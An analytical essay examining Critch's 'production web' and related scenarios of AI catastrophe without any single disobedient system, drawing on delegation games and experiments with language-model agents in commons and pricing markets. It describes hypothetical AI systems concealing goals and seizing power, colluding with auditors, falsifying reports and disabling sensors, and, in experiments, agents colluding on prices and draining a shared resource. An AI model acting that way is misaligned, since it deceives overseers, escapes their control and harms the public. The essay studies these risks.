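# Catastrophe without a misaligned AI: obedient systems, collective failure and the concepts that can describe it

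## The production-web scenario and five test cases

Most writing about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns a system that turns against its makers. A smaller literature describes a catastrophe in which every AI system obeys its operator (the person or organisation whose instructions it follows). The companies and institutions that run on these systems still collectively drift away from what people need, and by the time people see this clearly, they can no longer correct it.

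The best-known example is the "production web", which Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published in March 2021 in the post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He wanted stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person or machine causing it. The story's several versions differ in which jobs are automated first and how the banks respond. The first, version 1a, begins with managers.

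### How the web forms

Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology firms use it to build "management assistants". This software analyses a company's cash flows, workflows, messages and the relationships among its staff, then recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them, even in settling conflicts, so they automate most of their own work.

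The tools spread through nearly every industry and up the hierarchy, in some firms as far as the chief executive. A firm that doesn't adopt them is slower than its rivals and loses ground, so even reluctant owners have a reason to automate and adoption no longer depends on enthusiasm.

Firms close to full automation finish work faster, handle more deals at once and negotiate more creatively. A small economy develops among them, covering materials, real estate, construction and utilities. It also includes a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything given the right materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. Together these firms can make everything they need to keep producing, without input from any outside company. This closed loop is the production web. One firm in the web then develops an engineering version of the management assistant that can write software,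 including upgrades to the original. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

People outside the web are doing well at this point, since goods and services have become very cheap. But the firms now strike deals faster than human-run banks can move the money, so they switch to purely digital currencies. The switch leaves regulators without a paper trail, and audits turn up little that a person can interpret. The companies' boards, still made up of humans, cannot tell whether the firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. The courts cannot help either, because antitrust law relies on the consumer welfare standard. Under that standard, a company does wrong roughly when its customers pay more or get worse goods, and these customers are getting a lot for very little money.

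Eventually everyone agrees that the firms have been pursuing ends incompatible with human survival. By then their plants are everywhere, well defended, and supply people's basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The firms no longer need human goodwill, and less and less of what they do benefits people. Resources that humans need but machines do not run down until people can no longer live. Critch's examples are farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

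This is a hypothetical story, and Critch does not assign it a probability. He expects readers to find it easy to imagine because it is driven by competitive pressure to produce, which is already familiar. That seems right for the early steps, which resemble things firms do now. It is much less clear for the last steps, because Critch goes from cheap goods for everyone to the air running out in only a few sentences, without explaining there why firms that once sold to people would let their customers die.

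A later version is more careful here. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale harms from AI according to who is accountable for them, retold the story as an example of harm for which nobody in particular is responsible. They reduced it to four steps:

1. AI spreads during a period when it helps the people who use it.
2. People gradually hand over control, because institutions work faster when they automate internally and close deals faster when they deal with other automated firms.
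3. People cannot agree on when, or by how much, to slow the process down.
4. Once the loop has closed, the firms have no incentive from production or consumption to protect human well-being, and in time they become harmful.

They also left the ending open. In their version, humanity has to decide when and how to stop the web by physical means. At best, people shut it down, but doing so causes decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. At worst, they end up in a military conflict with the companies, or humanity perishes before it can organise a defence.

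As a precedent, Critch and Russell cited the "flash crash" of 2010, when interactions between many companies' stock-trading algorithms caused the US stock market to lose more than a trillion dollars of value in minutes. The crash is evidence that automated systems with different owners can jointly do damage that nobody chose. It is not evidence for the closed loop or the point of no return, since people stepped in and reversed the damage. For those, Critch and Russell had only analogies. Humans built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very hard to regulate, let alone close. Ants that feed on acacia trees eventually lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the trees. These comparisons make it plausible that dependence can become hard to reverse, but they don't show how likely that is in an economy run by AI.

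Critch lists many precursors to the story. The closest are two essays by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) described "multipolar traps", competitions in which anyone can get ahead by sacrificing something that everyone values, and those who refuse lose to those who accept. A garment maker who wants to pay his workers more cannot do it if a rival will then undercut him. Two years later, in *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander imagined a battery company that replaces its inventor, its workers and its chief executive with algorithms and robots, each time for sound commercial reasons. An algorithm-run fund then buys the company, and its batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials for similar companies. His simplest closed loop has two members: one firm turns steel into mining robots, the other uses mining robots to produce steel, and they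 trade with each other indefinitely. He doubted that any of this would happen. Companies come into existence to serve people, or to serve other companies that do, and the chain of ownership should eventually lead to a human shareholder. A loop without people could therefore arise only by accident, perhaps through a hundred layers of firms, each serving the next slightly wrongly. He also expected superintelligence to arrive in a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it. Critch's story partly meets the doubt that such a loop would arise, because its loop forms without anyone intending it, as firms trade with whichever partners are quickest, but it does less to resolve the point about shareholders.

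### What to call it

Deciding what to call a catastrophe in which no single system disobeyed requires a definition of obedience. In this section, a system is individually obedient if it does what its operator intends, does not deceive the operator and accepts the operator's corrections. This definition covers only one system and its operator, not the effects on third parties or the combined effects of many obedient systems.

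Much of the vocabulary of AI risk, by contrast, consists of agent-centric concepts, which apply only if some particular AI system has a faulty goal or behaves wrongly. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) lays out a standard argument for catastrophe in two premises. The first is that humanity will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents, meaning agents whose goals depart from the intended ones. The second is that such agents would probably pursue certain values so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power. The argument may well be sound, but neither premise applies in a world without misaligned agents, whatever else happens to the people there.

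The choice of name has practical consequences. Suppose a developer tests each of its models for deception and resistance to correction. If all the firms in a production web ran on obedient systems, those systems would all pass. One could conclude that the tests have a gap, or that the danger is a matter for competition policy or politics rather than for AI developers.

A second distinction is between multipolar and unipolar scenarios. The production web is multipolar, meaning that it involves many AI systems or AI-enabled powers, none of them dominant. The term comes from the study of international relations, and *Multipolar Scenarios*, a short reference entry, defines such a scenario as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world. The opposite is unipolar. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, described the extreme form, a world order with a single decision-making agency at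 the top that can, among other things, prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A few people with AI systems that obey them in everything could fit that definition, so a world can be unipolar without an AI having rebelled.

### Five cases

The following cases vary these features. Each specifies some facts that would be hard to find out in practice, so that any disagreement over how to classify a case is about the concept and not the facts.

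1. *Takeover.* One AI system, more capable than the people who oversee it, has goals that its operator never intended. It conceals them, behaves well for as long as anyone could stop it, and then seizes power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers a catastrophe of this type, in which an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the capacity to dominate humanity turns out to be misaligned and takes control of the future away from people. This is the case that most of the literature has in mind, and a risk concept that missed it would be of little use.

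2. *Production web, strict version.* Events run as in version 1a, except that every system is individually obedient from beginning to end. The stipulation is necessary because the original leaves the point in doubt. Critch gives his firms objectives that consist of large, opaque networks of parameters, left over from the early days of the management software, and readers have disputed whether firms like that are really doing what their owners want. In the strict version a board tells its system to decide faster and consult less, because rival boards have already done the same. The system warns the board what this will cost. The board insists, and the system complies. Nobody lies to anybody, and the outcome is the one Critch describes. Whether so much obedience could really lead there is a separate question.

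3. *Flash war.* This is Critch's story too. Country A builds AI that monitors the arsenals of foreign powers, and Country B does likewise. Each wants to deter the other, so each sets its system to answer any perceived attack with the annihilation of the enemy and the enemy's allies. One day Country A's system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. In a companion version people stand between the detectors and the weapons, under public orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack; it misinforms one of the teams, and the result is the same. Critch accepts that one could call this an accident and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. He adds that the practice of deterring threats with threats is also an essential part of the cause. The case fits awkwardly with the definition of obedience. The faulty detector does not do what its operator intends, yet it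 has no goal of its own, practises no deliberate deception and resists no correction, and everything else in both countries works as its designers meant it to.

4. *Prosperous delegation.* People hand most decisions about production, trade and administration to AI systems, and they live well. They keep the ability to take any of those decisions back, and it is a real ability: they can tell when something is going wrong, and the systems give way when people step in. In *Ascended Economy?* Alexander pictured something close to this, with governments or charities giving every citizen a few shares in the automated economy. He thought it would be a really good outcome, at least temporarily. The case also looks a lot like the first years of the production web, when, as Critch and Russell tell it, the quality of life improves in almost every country. Someone living through those years could not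 easily say which of the two worlds they were in. The difference lies in whether people could still change course if they wanted to. Nothing catastrophic happens here, so the case serves as a check for false alarms.

5. *Ruling group.* A few people use obedient AI to take power and keep it. *AI-enabled coups*, the summary of a report on this danger, considers systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. It names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the likeliest plotters, and warns that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. Today even a dictator depends on other people, on soldiers to apply force and civil servants to run the state, and those people can refuse. AI that does their work and always obeys would remove that check. *Misalignment or misuse?* reaches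 a similar worry from the side of alignment: an AGI that faithfully pursues human goals will also pursue thoughtless or malicious ones, and if several people have access to such a system, any one of them could try to subjugate everybody else. In this case the rulers can still correct or stop every system they own. The rest of humanity cannot.

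## What it means for each system to obey, and whether the scenario allows it

In the strict version of the production web, every system is individually obedient, but "obedient" can mean several things. A system can do what an order literally says, what the person giving it meant, or what would be good for that person. It can also obey a manager while failing the shareholders, or serve the shareholders while failing everyone else. Several readers of Critch's story think it depends on blurring these differences. They argue that if the firms' systems really obeyed, the firms would not let their own shareholders die.

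### What a system can be faithful to

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things that an AI system could align with. Gabriel mainly had one person and one system in mind.

1. Instructions: the system does what the person tells it to do.
2. Expressed intentions: it does what the person means it to do.
3. Revealed preferences: it does what the person's behaviour shows they prefer.
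4. Informed preferences: it does what the person would want if they were rational and informed.
5. Interest: it does what is objectively best for the person.
6. Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that.

A system can meet one of these standards and fail the next. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got what he asked for. In the racing game CoastRunners, an AI agent trained to score points went round in circles, scored highly and never finished the race. A system that understands intentions avoids such mistakes, but people also intend foolish and harmful things. Their behaviour is no safer a guide, because some people are addicted or malicious, and people who have always had little may learn to want little. Well-informed people can still have malicious preferences. An action such as theft can also be in someone's interest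 and still be wrong.

Of the options on this list, the definition of individual obedience uses intention, and it adds honesty and the acceptance of corrections. Alignment researchers call its core intent alignment, which means that a system tries to do what its operator wants it to do. The strict version depends on this choice, because a system faithful to values might refuse a board's order to protect the people it would hurt, and it would then be disobedient. Gabriel favours a mixed design, in which people direct the system within moral limits, such as a ban on harming others. Such systems might well stop a production web, but only by overruling the boards.

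Revealed preferences are a particularly poor guide to what people want in a competitive market. A board automates because it would otherwise fall behind, so its conduct suggests that it likes speed. But as Gabriel points out, behaviour is informative only about choices that people actually face, and no single board can choose between a fast industry and a slow one. A system that learned from the board's conduct would therefore conclude that the board wants to go faster, even if every member would vote for a general slowdown. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a system should treat a preference as evidence of those and not as the final target. The board's reason for automating is that its rivals are fast. A system that understood this could tell the board that an agreement with its rivals would suit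 it better, although the system could not produce the agreement by itself.

### Whom it is faithful to

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research has tended to focus on a single human operator. A company has managers, a board, shareholders and customers, and it also affects people outside these groups. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a model can satisfy its users' preferences and still harm society, as the pursuit of "engagement" online has done by helping to spread misinformation.

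*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment, and this distinction matters most for the production web. A system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to third parties. It is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference is externalities, which are the harms and benefits of a decision to people other than the decision-maker.

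Korinek and Balwit give examples of a system that fails its operator and one that fails society. Ted wants a hiring tool free of racial bias, so he removes race from the training data, but the tool picks up the bias again through names and addresses and so fails Ted himself. Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, and he carries on after finding out that it is making politics much more polarised. His system does what he wants but fails society. In a second version of the example, Mark is dismayed by what he finds, and Korinek and Balwit use him to illustrate a goal that was too narrow for its own operator. He gives the system the same assignment both times, and only his reaction differs. So to judge whether a firm's system is obedient, one has to know what its board thinks of the output, as well as the output itself, and whether the board, knowing the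 facts, told the system to continue.

Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and they acknowledge that these could be different parties. They are different in the production web, where technology firms write the management assistants and other companies run them. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that alignment research has neglected the relation between developer and user. The developer chose every feature the user deals with, and it maintains and may revise those features. A system can therefore serve the user well at a given moment without the developer doing what it owes the user, and an assistant that is faithful to a company today could change with the next update.

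Similar gaps exist within a company. Suppose a manager tells an assistant to meet a quarterly target, and it does so by cutting maintenance but reports this only to the manager, so it has obeyed the manager but failed the board. The board might itself ask for a higher share price and get one, but one reader in the online discussion of Critch's story warned that the value of a share is not the same as value to the shareholder, who also needs clean water and somewhere to live. Even a firm that looked after its shareholders in every respect could ruin the river of a town where nobody owns its shares.

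### What Critch's text says about the firms' goals

Version 1a does not meet the strict condition. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch says that one could loosely describe each firm's objective as maximising production, but that its true objective lies in its opaque parameters. Opacity alone is not disobedience, because a system can do what its operator intends even if nobody can read its parameters. But people later realise that the firms have been optimising for objectives misaligned with human survival. The humans on the firms' boards die along with the public, so unless they wanted to die, their systems were not doing what they intended.

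Korinek and Balwit divide delegation into three steps: the person works out a goal, conveys it to the system, and the system turns it into action. In version 1a the fault seems to lie in conveying the goal. Training gave the firms habits that once made money for their owners, and nobody replaced those habits when they stopped serving the owners. The boards' doubt about whether their companies are merely appeasing humanity also suggests this fault, since a board could ask an honest system, which might not know the answer but would not be appeasing anyone.

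Version 1c comes closer to allowing obedience. Some banks automate and handle the firms' money, and regulators demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract so much business that stricter ones relax theirs or lose importance. When some people ask for a shutdown, their governments find that a shutdown would take a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The firms may still be obedient here, since a government is not a firm's operator, and a firm that defends its plants on its board's orders is obeying. But Critch keeps the opaque objectives in this version too, and people make the same discovery at the end.

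The fast version, 1d, is the furthest from a case of obedient systems. Its actors are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which Critch describes as software that brokers deals and takes a cut in a digital currency. Within months, some DAOs run anonymous news sites and select the stories so that the public thinks well of them. Homeowners receive free cars and yachts to discourage them from pressing for regulation. When a DAO brokers nuclear disarmament, lethal drones are sent to some heads of state to pressure them to comply. It is hard to say who operates such a program. If the operator is the person who deployed it, the news sites mislead that person too, and if there is no operator, the concept of obedience does not apply.

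To turn any of these into the strict version, one would have to change at least four things:

- The systems pursue what the boards intend now, and not the business practices of an earlier period.
- They tell the boards what they know, including where they expect the competition to lead.
- Every board can stop its own firm at any time, whatever defences the plants have against outsiders.
- When one system builds or upgrades another, the new one is obedient to the same people.

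After these changes, the boards have all the information their systems have about what is happening, and each board can halt its own part in it, so the catastrophe needs some other cause.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on intent alignment, pressed this point in the comments under the post. He agreed that competition makes firms produce and save a great deal, but argued that a firm aligned with its shareholders would also automate fully, join the same network of trades and produce about as efficiently as any other. He asked where such a firm would end up using its resources against its shareholders' interests. In his view, competition may explain why firms invest so much, but it doesn't determine what people do with the returns. If food or oxygen ran short, an aligned firm would work as hard to secure them as other firms work to build factories,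 and its automated chief executive would explain the danger to the board.

One possible answer is that firms which spend anything on people lose to firms that reinvest everything. Christiano thought this effect was much too slow. He estimated that if people on average save 99% of their income and one person saves only 95%, that person's share of the world's wealth will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. In the simplest model, where wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction saved, the person's wealth multiplies by 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so their share falls by only about 31%. Under either estimate, the person becomes thousands of times richer. This assumes that property is secure and that both savers earn the same return. Christiano considered war and expropriation bigger threats than differences in saving.

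Critch's main reply was about oversight rather than spending. It is the source of the strict version's board, which orders its system to consult less. The automated chief executive is following an instruction when it stops checking in, and it then makes many trade-offs that the board wishes it didn't have to make. Each board wishes the others would stop giving this order, but none manages to arrange that.

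Critch also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing. He thought it unsafe to treat a nearly aligned system as a perfectly aligned one, because 0.9999 is very close to 1 but 0.9999 raised to the power of a million is practically zero. The arithmetic is right, but it applies to an economy only if the small errors compound and nobody corrects them. Christiano was happy to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but still considered the story's systems misaligned. For him, a system that keeps its owner content from one decision to the next while drifting ever further from what the owner really wants was a central example of misalignment. Critch would have called the firms' opaque objectives "imperfectly aligned", but he was willing to call them "misaligned".

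Another reader suggested that the two men had different check-ins in mind. If one team can bring a system back into line in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned, and skipping the check is a business decision. If the check takes a large part of the human effort that went into training the system, the system is badly misaligned. The strict version needs the easy kind of check, which is a problem because the easier a check is, the less a firm gains by skipping it. The problem isn't fatal, because a check that takes little labour can still cause a long delay in a market where rivals close thousands of deals in an afternoon.

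Later in the exchange, Critch turned from firms to cultures. Two cultures both want to preserve human values, but one develops a subculture that puts efficiency and power first. The subculture makes that culture more productive, so the other culture lets a similar group develop to keep up. Critch noted that the members of such a subculture are misaligned with humanity's survival, while their technology is aligned with them. Christiano asked why people who want power for its own sake should beat people who care about human flourishing and invest to have influence later. Critch answered that the easiest way to gain influence is often to copy the power-seekers or invest in them, but this doesn't explain how the power-seekers got ahead in the first place.

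Critch also expected the production-minded parts of rival societies to cooperate more easily than the societies themselves could. Christiano asked for a concrete case. He said an American manufacturer that gave its know-how to Chinese competitors would lose out to one that sold it, so he saw no reason for competition to favour the generous firm. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained by it, but self-interested firms with obedient systems could do that too. Critch and Christiano did not resolve the question.

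Others took Christiano's side. Vanessa Kosoy, also an alignment researcher, thought that the systems in the story fail their own users. She added that people with obedient systems could ask them to design ways to cooperate. Carl Shulman, who works on the long-term consequences of AI, argued that a handful of great powers account for much of the world economy and already regulate companies for reasons far less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers didn't lie to them, the leaders of these powers would learn that they were about to die along with everybody else, and they are few enough to strike a bargain. He allowed for an exception if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could prevent it.

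Critch was less confident. In reply to Shulman, he estimated a chance of 10% or more that, this century, two or more cultures will gradually give up control over their technology until humanity dies out against its will. This outcome is broader than the production web. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3% at most. These are personal estimates, and neither man had a model or data that could settle the disagreement.

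Rohin Shah, who summarised the story for his *Alignment Newsletter*, took a view between these positions. He held that the story depends on failures of both coordination and intent alignment, and that it would stop being very plausible if people fixed either one. Critch agreed. In a separate discussion, Christiano claimed more narrowly that intent alignment would be enough to avoid the production web, though not every danger from AI. Shah's view implies that the strict version, which stipulates that there is no alignment failure, is much less likely than the original, but doesn't rule it out.

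### A similar story with misaligned machines

Shah also had in mind a story that Christiano posted in April 2021, soon after Critch's. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, machine-learning systems run factories, manage investments and design weapons. People soon cannot follow what the systems are doing, so they judge the systems by results, such as whether the money arrives and whether cities hold out in war games. Outer alignment is roughly the question of whether the objective used in training matches what the designers want.

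The early warnings include a financial adviser that puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory that colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist, and defending drones in a war game that let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of it still look good. People respond sensibly by penalising any result that later turns out to be false and by adding cameras, sensors and auditors to check the existing auditors. This works for years. The systems learn to avoid anything that people would eventually notice and dislike, which is not quite the same as avoiding harm. In the end, machines disable the sensors, seize the data centres, replace the training data with permanently good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

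From outside, much of Christiano's story looks like the production web. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, consumers get excellent products, and human chief executives rely on software for their talking points. Countries are also under competitive pressure, since any that halted the process alone would become militarily irrelevant. Yet Christiano said that every machine in his story is misaligned, because each pursues outcomes that look good in hindsight, whether or not people get what they want. He rejected the reading that the machines are helpful and the harm comes from their interactions, and he pointed to how particular systems behave. The watchdogs, for instance, frighten or reassure people depending on what those people asked for, whereas an aligned watchdog would explain as best it could what was going on and which policies might help.

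The same test applies to the production web. Growth figures and factories would look alike in both worlds, so one would have to find out whether a firm's system answers its board honestly when the answer is unwelcome. Christiano described his story as one in which alignment is harder, society copes better and the outcome is worse than he expected, rather than as a forecast.

### Which versions survive

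If people die in a world of automated firms, it seems that either some system failed its operator, or the operators could not or would not use their control to prevent the deaths. Critch's four versions, as written, and Christiano's story all involve systems that failed their operators. The danger they describe may be real, but better alignment of individual systems would remove much of it.

The boards could still trap one another, each forced to keep up with the rest, but in a narrower range of cases than Critch's ending suggests. When farmland and drinking water run short, a board can order its firm to set aside land and wells for the shareholders, and an obedient firm that can build almost anything should be able to do it. But no firm can reserve the oxygen in the open air, and one firm's restraint hardly helps while the others continue. Obedient firms could therefore kill their own owners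 this way only through some shared resource that all of them damage, and only if governments also failed to act in time. Shulman expected leaders who faced their own deaths to behave as they have with nuclear weapons, which they have so far not used on one another, rather than as they have with the climate. That expectation is reasonable if the danger is sudden and obvious, but weaker if the damage builds up over decades.

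A version in which the operators do not represent everyone is easier to defend. Christiano's question is only about shareholders. When Critch remarked that many people already feel used by their employers, Christiano called this an important complaint about whom the economy serves, but a different matter from firms failing their owners. The strict version can rely on this distinction. The systems obey the boards, the boards serve the owners, and the owners do very well, but everyone who used to live by selling their labour now depends on taxes, law and goodwill. Every system has direct alignment, but society as a whole lacks social alignment. This isn't quite Critch's catastrophe, because some people survive and remain in charge. It is closer to the case of the ruling group, except that these owners never set out to take power.

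The dilemma does not cover cases where everyone is simply mistaken. One participant in the discussion described a flash war in which leaders trust their AI systems on military matters because the systems are so good at other things. The systems commit both sides to instant retaliation and persuade the leaders, in good faith, that this is safe. Shulman replied that systems powerful enough for such a job should be able to foresee the disaster. He may be right about systems that are strong in every field, but the example involves systems whose abilities are uneven.

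The same could happen in a production web. The firms' systems might honestly misjudge how fast a vital resource is running down, or how long people have left to stop the process, and the boards would carry on because they believed the forecasts. Such systems would still count as individually obedient, since the definition does not require them to be right. Systems at many firms would have to make the same mistake for this to lead to catastrophe. They could plausibly do so, because in version 1a most of them are variants of a single published algorithm.

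## How competition turns obedient decisions into a result no operator wants

In the strict version of the production web, a board orders its system to consult people less because rival boards have already given that order. Yet every board might prefer that none of them had given it. A small game with made-up numbers shows how both can be true.

Ten firms compete, and each runs on an obedient AI system whose larger decisions a person reviews. Each firm can drop this review. Doing so earns it 3, because it closes deals sooner. It also costs every firm 0.5, itself included, because errors spread through the suppliers and customers that they share. A firm's payoff depends on its own choice and on how many of the others drop the review:

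| Other firms that drop the review | Payoff for keeping it | Payoff for dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 9 | −4.5 | −2 |

Whatever the others do, a firm is 2.5 better off without the review. It keeps the whole gain of 3 and bears only 0.5 in damage, while the other nine together bear 4.5. All ten therefore drop the review and end up at −2 each, although keeping it would have left them at 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

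Obedience does not alter these payoffs. If a board asks its system whether to drop the review, the system will truthfully answer that the firm would gain 2.5. It may also warn about where this leads, but it will carry out the order promptly. The systems' capability does matter, because it affects how much a firm gains by dropping the review. The dilemma exists while that gain is between 0.5 and 5. Below 0.5 no firm would drop the review, and above 5 all ten would be better off without it. When people make most decisions, waiting for a second opinion is only a small disadvantage, and the gain from dropping the review might be 0.3. Once machines decide in seconds, the same wait is a larger disadvantage, and the gain could rise to 3, which would put the firms in the dilemma.

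The firms may be able to avoid this result if they face the choice every year. Suppose each keeps the review as long as all the others do, and drops it for good after the first breach. The first firm to drop it gains 2.5 once and then loses 2 every year after. It ends up worse off if it values next year's money at more than 5/9 (about 56%) of this year's. Few firms discount the future more steeply than that, so impatience is probably not the main obstacle. The bigger difficulties are that the firms must be able to see one another's choices, and that one careless firm among ten is enough to end the arrangement.

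### Failures of control and failures of cooperation

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) analyse such situations in general terms in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a delegation game, each operator hands all decisions to its own AI agent, and the agents interact. Each combination of the agents' actions has one set of payoffs for the agents, based on what they are pursuing, and another for the operators. A control problem arises when an agent fails to act on its operator's preferences, as when a self-driving car takes the motorway although its passenger wanted the coast road. A cooperation problem arises when the agents work badly together, as when two cars follow their passengers' preferences faithfully but cause a jam by taking the same route.

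Each problem can come from preferences or from competence, which gives four measures, all running from 0 to 1:

- *Individual alignment* (IA) is how closely an agent's preferences match its operator's. Sourbut and colleagues put both on a common scale and subtract half the distance between them from 1, so that identical preferences score 1 and opposite ones 0.
- *Individual capability* (IC) is how close an agent comes to the best response to what the others are doing. An agent that falls short by a fraction ε of what it could gain or lose scores 1 − ε.
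- *Collective alignment* (CA) is how closely the agents' preferences match those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the welfare of the whole group.
- *Collective capability* (CC) is how far the agents get beyond the result that their separate interests would lead to.

The last measure needs the idea of an equilibrium, a situation in which no agent can do better by changing only its own action. Let W be the highest average payoff the agents could reach together, E the average in their worst equilibrium if all of them respond perfectly, and F the same average if they make mistakes of size ε. Agents with collective capability CC achieve an average of at least F + CC(W − E). The main theorem then limits L, the amount by which the operators' average payoff falls short of the best they could have had:

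L ≤ (4K/n) Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(E − F) + (1 − CC)(W − E)] + R

Here mᵢ is the strength of operator i's preferences, K is a constant that depends on how one measures distance between preferences, and r converts the agents' units into the operators'. The remainder R is zero if the conversion is the same for every agent-operator pair, or if all the agents want the same thing. The first term covers misaligned agents. Inside the brackets, E − F covers individual mistakes and the rest covers the failure to cooperate.

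For the ten firms, alignment and individual capability are perfect, so the first term and E − F are both zero. W is 0 and E is −2, which leaves L ≤ 2(1 − CC). If the agents have no ability to cooperate (CC = 0), the limit is 2, which is exactly what each firm loses. Better control over the individual systems cannot reduce this loss, because control is already perfect.

The loss can be far worse. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when the agents are perfectly aligned and capable, the operators can lose almost the entire range between their ideal and worst payoffs at the only equilibrium. In the ten-firm example, this happens if the gain from dropping the review falls from 3 to 0.51. Each firm still gains a net 0.01 by dropping it, so all ten do, and each ends at −4.49. Each firm's best possible outcome is 0.01 and its worst is −4.5, so each loses over 99% of the range.

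The theorem is less useful for explaining how agents might avoid such losses. Collective capability is defined by the results agents achieve, whether through commitments, communication, norms or institutions, so saying that agents with perfect collective capability would escape the dilemma nearly repeats the definition. The model also counts only people who have an agent, so its averages leave out customers, workers and neighbours who don't have one.

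### Four agents and one energy reserve

Experiments can test whether language models behave like the players in such games. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of the same model each manage a small electricity producer with a surplus by day and a shortage at night. Each agent could charge its own battery, switch off part of its demand, or add to or draw on a shared reserve. After using its own surplus, each still needed 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night, or 11 kWh in total.

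The reserve held up to 60 kWh and started at 30. Like a fish stock, it regrew fastest when half full. In the main comparison, the researchers varied only the speed of regrowth, setting the maximum per round at 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh. The agents could not communicate or see one another's withdrawals. Three models (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3) played 24 rounds, ten times in each condition.

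As long as regrowth could cover the 11 kWh, the reserve stayed at or very near a healthy level. When it couldn't, all three models overdrew the reserve. In the harshest condition, the reserve was on average 39% to 58% below the level at which it regrows fastest, depending on the model, and the agents practically emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. They then had to buy expensive power from the grid, and made over 93% of those purchases in the second half of the run. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's average shortfall from 46% to 10%, but did not help GPT or Grok.

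The agents were obedient in a limited sense. The prompt told each one to maintain its own supply for as long as the run lasted and warned that heavy use would shrink the reserve for everyone, "including you". They seem to have tried to follow it, although the experiment did not test whether they would deceive an operator or resist correction. But the goal included maintaining their supply in the later rounds, and they did that badly.

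The game was also not a true prisoner's dilemma. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested players would have preserved the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, but would have drained it in the scarce conditions if they valued each round at 90%. The models behaved like the less patient players. Poor planning, a weak grasp of how the reserve regrows and a failure to coordinate would all produce the same behavior, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. It is good evidence that agents following harmless instructions can ruin something they all depend on, but weaker evidence that competent agents would, since two of the three models are small versions built for low cost.

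### Agents that set prices

In pricing experiments, the agents cooperate much better, and their customers pay higher prices as a result. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) simulated two rival firms that each let GPT-4 set their prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating with the rival.

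Fish and colleagues ran 21 simulations with each of two prompts. Under both, prices settled above the competitive level, at which neither firm could gain in a single period by changing its price. One prompt reminded the agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. The other only repeated the profit goal, and it brought the firms close to the profits of a monopolist. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, but by the researchers' measure 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether these warnings affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's plans with a warning about price wars, and prices rose substantially. They report that their main results hold with the newer GPT-5.2.

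These agents were obedient, since each firm asked for long-run profit and got it. The two firms faced a dilemma much like that of the ten, with undercutting each other in place of dropping the review, and their agents largely escaped it. Here, though, the public would have been better off if the agents had failed to cooperate, so collective capability among operators does not guarantee a good result for their customers.

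Whether prices stay high depends on how firms set up their agents. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a more competitive market, where the goods are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Prices there ended near cost in 25 of 28 pairings of standard learning algorithms after ten million periods. Language models that read the full price history and named one price each period kept prices high. Other models read only a summary of past results and, every 25 periods, set probabilities from which the software drew their prices. When these models played against one another, prices moved towards the competitive level. An inspector who examined only the model and its prompt could miss this difference in setup. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are also harder to sustain when firms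 differ in how much they care about future profit, because the less patient firm has more reason to undercut.

German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide evidence from a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day or quicker reactions to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such signs appeared within four weeks, and about a fifth of stations qualified. Because stations that adopt may differ from the rest, they used the adoption rate across a station's brand to isolate the effect of the software.

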